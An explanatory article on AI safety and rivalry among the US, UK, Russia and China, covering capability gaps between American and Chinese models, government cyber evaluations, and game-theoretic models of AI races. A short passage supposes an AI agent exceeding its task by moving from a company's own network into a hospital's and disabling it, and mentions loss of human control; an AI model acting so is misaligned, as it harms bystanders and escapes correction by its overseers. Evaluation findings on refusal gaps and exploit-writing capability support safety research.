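# AI safety and rivalry between the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and China

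## The four governments and the standards in dispute

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of its work is technical, but it also has an international side because the most capable systems come from companies in the United States and China, whose governments treat each other as rivals. The United Kingdom and Russia build far less, but in 2023 the British government founded a state institute to test advanced AI, and Russia is a nuclear power that anyone drafting a worldwide rule would have to take into account. The four governments differ over what rules AI developers should follow, who should write them and who should check that developers obey.

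### Frontier models, their makers and their testers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that one system can write software, work through scientific problems and operate a computer, whereas many older AI systems did a single job, such as recognising faces. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, the strongest model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, scores 126. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model OpenAI released three years later, scores 146, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

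The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three American companies at the frontier, compared with dozens of Chinese companies that take turns near the top. The Chinese developers include technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and TikTok's owner ByteDance) and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

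Most of the Chinese companies also make their best models open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. The strongest American models are closed-weight, which means outsiders can use them only through a service the developer controls.

Britain has no leading developer of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Epoch AI lists its models as American. Russia's two main developers are the state-controlled bank Sber and the search company Yandex. Both trail the United States and China, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts "far ahead of everyone else".

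Governments have begun to test these models themselves. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the standards agency. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary contact in government for testing, and CAISI also has orders to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. Russia has no publicly known body that tests frontier models.

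### The gap between American and Chinese models

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, counting from the release of the first American model that performed as well as a new Chinese one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to two Chinese models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks, where it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. It was just under seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, where it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long ones. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

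AISI warns that the tests covered only cyber capabilities, so these figures do not show how far apart the models are in other fields. They also do not indicate whether the next open-weight models will match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The second caveat is important because a lag measured in months doesn't show how much capabilities improved in that time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, which adds confidence because the two institutes used different tests. But on one of CAISI's benchmarks of offensive skill, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, while Mythos Preview, a model only two months older, earned 57%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came a month later, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)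 found that it was also significantly below the most recent frontier models.

For capability in general, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

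So a model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. When CAISI (2026) did this in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

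DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the discrepancy comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI measured 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or its training data can contain the answers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that evaluators who use outside companies to run a Chinese model may get a degraded version, which would overstate the gap. CAISI avoided that problem by running the model on servers it controlled.

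Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by less, an average of four months from January to the end of May 2026. That comparison covers models from any country, although the best open ones are mostly Chinese. In the newest measurement, dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's running list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber.

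Press reports from October and November disagree about whether the American lead over China is shrinking or growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. This is the difference in scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and it cannot be converted into months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, projects that the gap will grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and American developers make it harder to copy their models' abilities. The article cites Epoch AI's cyber figure as if it covered capability in general. It also reports a wide gap in current scores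 on another index, with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model.

The lag seems to be about six months, though four or eight months is plausible depending on the field and the test. It is unclear whether the lag has grown or shrunk since the summer.

### Codes, tests and thresholds

A safety standard is an agreed way to judge whether an AI system, or the company behind it, is safe enough. It can be a code, a test or a threshold.

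A safety code is a set of written rules, or sometimes a piece of software, that developers follow to make harm less likely. One example is the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish how it would assess severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks below limits set beforehand. Zhipu AI, later renamed Z.ai, accepted the commitments alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

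A safety test, or evaluation, looks for dangers by measuring what a model can do or tends to do. AISI uses a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a model must complete an attack of 32 consecutive steps without human help. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. Each model gets ten runs, with a limit on how much text it may process, and AISI records the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

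A high score would not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulated network has no defenders who respond and does not penalize an attacker for setting off alarms. When a model scores low, AISI cannot tell from the record whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. CAISI's simpler test avoids this second problem because it consists of 285 separate security puzzles. The pass rates were 71% for GPT-5.5, 66% for Mythos Preview and 39% for GLM-5.2.

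These are all tests of ability. CAISI also tested what a model tends to do by sending GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, but it refused none of ten harder tasks of the same general kind that lacked the malicious wording.

A threshold ties a test result to an action. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may then release the model only with sufficient safeguards. At the next level, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development. Without a threshold, a test result obliges nobody to act, which is one reason governments can agree on testing more easily than on what should follow from it.

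### Accidents, misuse and attacks

An accident here means serious harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, an AI agent that a company told to look for weaknesses in its own network might continue into a hospital's network and disable it. The most serious accident discussed in the literature is loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

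In cases of misuse, the user intends the harm and the system does what it is asked, as when a criminal uses the same agent to extort money from the hospital. Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

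In a deliberate attack, a state uses AI as a weapon against another state. The attacking government may have built or commissioned the system for that purpose and will not welcome a standard that disables it. An attack can also turn into an accident, for example if a military AI agent sent against one network spreads to others it was supposed to leave alone.

The distinction matters in practice for rivals. Two hostile governments can both want fewer accidents and have reason to keep dangerous tools from criminals, while each may want to preserve its own means of attack. A single test can be relevant to all three aims. People who worry about accidents or crime can treat a model's score on AISI's simulated network as a warning, while a military planner can use the same score to judge what the model could do in an attack.

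### What makes competition a race

In ordinary competition, a company can come second and still make sales. Chinese AI companies are all suffering from what Bloomberg Intelligence calls a brutal price war, in a market with more than 1,100 language models, but a company that releases its model a month late loses only roughly a month of sales. A race is competition in which each side expects a large gain from being first or a large loss from being second. In a race, a side that takes an extra month, for safety testing or any other reason, can lose everything it hoped to gain.

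In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to one another, each comparing its stock with the other's. An arms race need not have an end point, and it can go on for decades without either side gaining a permanent lead. Competition over AI could include an arms race, for instance in autonomous weapons, or it could be a race between companies that involves no weapons.

A race is defined by what the competitors expect, and American officials have described AI in those terms. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox Business that winning meant "the U.S. will continue to be the dominant power in the world". On another occasion, quoted by 80,000 Hours, he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Kyle Chan, testifying to the House of Representatives' committee on China, argued that policymakers in Beijing have different expectations.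 He said they do not aim at artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at most mental work) and mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government. Whether the two states are racing therefore has to be judged on evidence, separately from the size of the gap between them.

The size of the gap still matters to the argument about safety, because a country that is ahead could in principle use part of its lead to proceed more carefully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a longer lead for this purpose how long it would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

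## How models of a race make accidents more likely

Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, to calculate how much of its lead a developer can give up for safety and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was an influential attempt to do this. A journal published it in 2016, and later researchers have extended it.

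### What a lead can buy

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish a system.

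A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. With an enmity of 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

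Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the strongest team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants s to be high, since a safer system is more likely to work, but every precaution costs it speed. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so its own system would then work with a probability just under s − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever

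s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader raises s until that gain disappears, choosing s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues explain this result only briefly, but it follows from the inequality. The second team chooses s − Δ and loses narrowly, which deters the leader from adding precautions. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

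If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.4, it chooses s = 0.75 and the chance falls to 25%. If enmity is 0.3, it can choose complete safety. When enmity is 0.4, second place is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to the second team. It would need a safety level below 0.45 to take the lead, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose s = 0.9 instead, second place would be worth 0.54, but the second team would overtake because it could do so with a safety level just under 0.6.

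The American lead of about six months cannot be used directly in this formula, because Δ measures a lead relative to the time a developer saves by dropping precautions. If dropping every precaution saved a year, a six-month lead would be a Δ of 0.5, and with an enmity of 1 the leader would accept a 50% chance of disaster. If it saved only three months, the same lead would be long enough for the leader to take every precaution. Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would have to be. In the model, a lead is long enough once Δ equals e, and a longer one does not reduce the risk further.

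Since s = Δ/e, halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing technologies and merging projects. Sharing the prize can also lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is how bad the firms consider those donations, on the same scale as enmity. When firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. In the example with a lead of 0.3, this lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 52%.

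Bova and colleagues find that firms stand to gain most from such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous. But a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and break its promise, and a government that won would have even less reason to fear the courts.

### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is small, skill matters little and a team can gain a great deal by skipping precautions. When µ is large, skill decides the race. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for three cases:

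| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the strongest team and the second. With n teams, that gap averages µ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves the lead that the winner can give up for safety. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster in this case falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

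In the first case in the table, neither team knows anything about anyone's capability, and neither cuts its safety. If a completely safe team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point, but it would also add one point of disaster risk in the half of all cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to make the cut. Armstrong and colleagues compare this ignorance with the position of researchers who know their own resources but have no idea how hard advanced AI will be to build.

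When capabilities become public, the teams can see how close the race is. A leader that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions, and close races are common enough to raise the average risk to 42%. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can stay safe without knowing how capable its rival is. A weak team takes risks, but it wins only if the other team is weak too. Private information is therefore usually less dangerous than public information, though it is more dangerous when both enmity and µ are low, as in the third case.

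Taken literally, the model supports secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy hinders the trust that would lower enmity.

A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), covers states that race to deploy a powerful military technology which could cause a disaster for all of them. In most circumstances, the race is less risky when the states know each other's capabilities than when that information is private. States that learn they are far apart compete less. Those that learn they are close cut safety drastically, but the first effect usually outweighs the second.

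Part of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Armstrong's race is fully decisive, because the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues let decisiveness vary and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. According to a related draft, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and take more risk than it would if it knew the truth.

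The American and British testing institutes' reports on Chinese models show both sides how far apart they are. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a report that shows a wide gap should ease the race, and one that shows a narrow gap could make it worse.

### Races that last many rounds

In Armstrong's model each team makes a single choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers can watch each other and earn money along the way. In each round, a developer that follows safety precautions pays a cost and moves forward one step, while one that ignores them pays nothing and moves v steps, where v is greater than 1. The developers divide a small benefit in each round, and the first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize.

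A developer that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that ignores them half the time has half that risk. If others find out that a developer is cutting corners, it earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some developers always follow precautions, some never do, and a conditional type follows them at first and then copies its opponent's previous move.

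When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two unsafe developers reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore be better off safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour spreads through the population only at a higher level of risk:

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

The 3 comes from how the developers divide the prize. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of half a prize. Imitation therefore favours unsafe developers until the risk is high enough to offset both their threefold advantage in prizes and their advantage in speed.

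If ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, regulation helps because the developers would all be better off if they all followed precautions, but imitation leads them not to. Above 78%, regulation changes nothing because developers follow precautions in their own interest. Below 33%, it does harm in the model because the benefits of speed exceed the expected losses.

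In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize at the end, and safe and conditional developers tend to do well. Developers can even be too cautious. With the costs and benefits that Han and colleagues use, and a 60% chance per round of getting caught, developers would earn more by taking risks whenever p is below about 22%, but they stay safe because they fear getting caught. A regulator who wanted to raise their earnings would have to encourage them to take risks.

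These conclusions depend on whose losses count. In the main model, welfare is the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when the racers share the damage from a setback, but a disaster that also killed people outside the race would justify precautions at risks much lower than 33%. Han and colleagues also assume a regulator with authority over every developer, and nobody has that authority over both American and Chinese companies.

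The amount of unsafe behaviour also depends on how developers are connected. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on different networks. Almost nothing changed when each developer competed only with its four neighbours on a grid. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer at nearly all levels of risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected developers.

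### States that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyses two states that can each hold back a dangerous new technology until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge of the technology rises at random from level 1 to level 3, where it can use the technology without any danger. Before then it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

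Consider two states that are both at level 2. If they wait, each has an even chance of being first to master the technology, so each expects to lose e/2. Now suppose that one of them deploys the weaker version. This attempt ends the race with probability q, by victory or disaster, and causes a disaster with probability d. The state avoids the expected loss of e/2 whenever the race ends, but it risks the disaster, so it stops waiting when

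q × e/2 > d, or q × e > 2d.

If q is 20% and d is 1%, it deploys when enmity is above 0.1. Below that, both states wait and no disaster happens.

A state that has fallen behind, at level 1, must either deploy a version it barely understands or wait until it catches up. In one of the paper's illustrations, deploying the level 1 version carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for a version of the same power once the state has reached level 2. If enmity is moderate, or if the level 1 version has little chance of winning, the state waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up. But if enmity is high and the level 1 version has a reasonable chance, the state deploys it at once, and the race would be safer if the state caught up. The leader may then take more risk too, in order to win before its rival causes a disaster.

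Armstrong and colleagues find that close races are the most dangerous, while Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on the trailing state. The findings differ mainly because the trailing state in the second model can win with a worse product. The two models can therefore have opposite implications for the gap between the United States and China. If China could gain a decisive advantage with systems six months behind the frontier, and if enmity is high, a narrower gap might be safer. If China could not gain such an advantage, narrowing the gap would add to the danger.

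Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to decide whether other countries should help the trailing state catch up or help the leader pull away. They think reducing enmity may work better. Enmity is one of the few factors in their model whose effect never changes direction, and it increases the risk wherever it has any effect. Even technical progress on safety can increase the risk, since a state may deploy a powerful system that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. This complicates the case for sharing safety research with a rival.

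*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies that must each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

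Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. A limit on resources could therefore make one industry safer and another more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can each help under some conditions. They do not model states, so applying these results to governments requires assuming that a government divides its resources as a firm would.

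### An experiment with paid players

All these results follow from assumptions about how competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of those assumptions on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

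The participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

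Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see their own and their opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

Over nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%. Unsafe development by both players therefore lowered their expected payoff only in the 60% and 90% groups.

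Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance. They predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's choices in the race would be related to their choices in a separate gambling task, which measured their appetite for risk. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference from both other groups.

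The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the registered hypotheses had failed. Such findings need confirmation, because a long enough search of any dataset will find some patterns due to chance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simplest version that accounts for earlier moves, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect stayed significant in the more detailed versions, but in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, it was much smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

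The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in one version of the detailed regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Players who started with an unsafe move tended to choose Unsafe later, but this was only marginally significant in the detailed analysis.

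Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these are causal estimates, because every move depends on the whole history of the game. They also simulated a population with four simple strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. The simulation reproduces the differences between the three groups, but it fits best with a lot of random behaviour.

The experiment shows that people will take a large risk in a race even when they know its exact size and would bear the loss themselves. It can't show how much of this was due to competition, because no participants developed the technology without a rival. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the models of Armstrong and of Stafford a disaster harms everyone, so a competitor has reason to fear its rival's carelessness as well as its rival's success.

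Governments differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less careful. They decide through officials, advisers and generals who may disagree with one another, and they have far more than £2 at stake. They can negotiate, threaten and inspect, which the players could not. But they do not know the true risk, and they often cannot tell whether a rival is cutting corners, whereas each player saw the opponent's last move on the screen and could match a safe choice with another.

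## Whether rivalry between real states has that effect

The models and the experiment show how competitors behave under stated rules. Applying their results to the United States and China requires four premises: that the two states are racing for the same prize, that safety work slows development, that states and companies cut safety when a rival is close, and that an accident would also harm the state that did not cause it. The last premise gives each government a reason to care how careful the other is. The evidence is much better for some of these premises than for others.

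### Whether China is racing

The American government says openly that it is in a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that only the United States talks this way, and that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They rely mostly on what they do not see, which includes the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race and any public behavior suggesting that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already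 pointed out that governments invest relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that many of the best models are open-weight. A government that expected AI to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models.

Both papers rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found no support in China's public rhetoric or known investments for the idea that China is in an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies spread the idea to win military partnerships and lighter regulation, but the article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The case therefore has fewer independent sources than it seems to. The idea could also be true even if the companies benefit from it.

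The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described artificial superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has said that he is aiming for AGI. The Wall Street Journal also reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists to avoid travelling to the United States, which weakens the point about researchers moving freely. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A government that intends to catch up would see the proposal that way, although catching up is a more modest aim than dominating.

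The missing signs of a race are also hard to interpret because China is short of chips. A government that wanted to race but had only a sixteenth of its rival's computing power might do much of what China does now, such as using open models to attract developers abroad and putting AI to work in factories while its chip industry caught up. American behaviour is not consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

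Chinese companies are competing to build the most advanced AI, and some say they want superintelligence, but nobody has shown that the Chinese state is racing for it. The companies' actions and statements may be enough to cause the trouble described in the models, since a race depends on what each side expects. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

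It is also unclear how much the winner would gain. The usual answer is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers widely believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI capability advanced in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead would be difficult, because AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models' weights, and a rival that feared defeat could sabotage or bomb data centres. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that warnings about a Chinese lead rarely specify which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long.

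One country could still gain a decisive advantage if AI systems began to build better AI systems very quickly, because a lead of a few months could then become enormous. But people would also be most likely to lose control of the systems in that situation, and if they did, neither country would have the advantage.

### What safety costs

Rendall and colleagues assume that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. The time saved depends on which precaution is skipped. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

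Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much each of these would delay AI progress:

| Precaution | Median forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all office work |
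| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay slows progress by only days because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and the estimates for the longest wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. All these estimates have wide margins of error. If they are roughly right, some precautions cause almost no delay, and even the longest wait would use up only part of the American lead over China.

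Safety can also be an advantage, because customers avoid unreliable products and armies cannot depend on unreliable weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen on their own side. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, even a critic, Karpf (2026), thinks that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race.

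This works for failures that the customer notices. If a supplier's AI agents attack somebody else's computers during a test, an office that uses its AI to write software has little commercial reason to switch. A small chance of losing control of a future model doesn't make the current one less useful. Anthropic itself seems to believe that safety measures can put it at a competitive disadvantage. In its share prospectus, it warned that they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog. The blog also quotes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

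Some people who favour speed argue that slowing down would not make AI safer. Safety researchers need capable models to study and hope to use them as assistants, so their work would slow down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models. They add that much of safety research consists of tests, and a test that finds danger is of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping. Amodei's position has changed with the technology. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, whereas the current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

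### What companies did with rivals close behind

In February 2026 Anthropic, a company known for its caution, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for dangerous models. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy roughly matches the prediction of Armstrong's model that precautions depend on the size of the lead.

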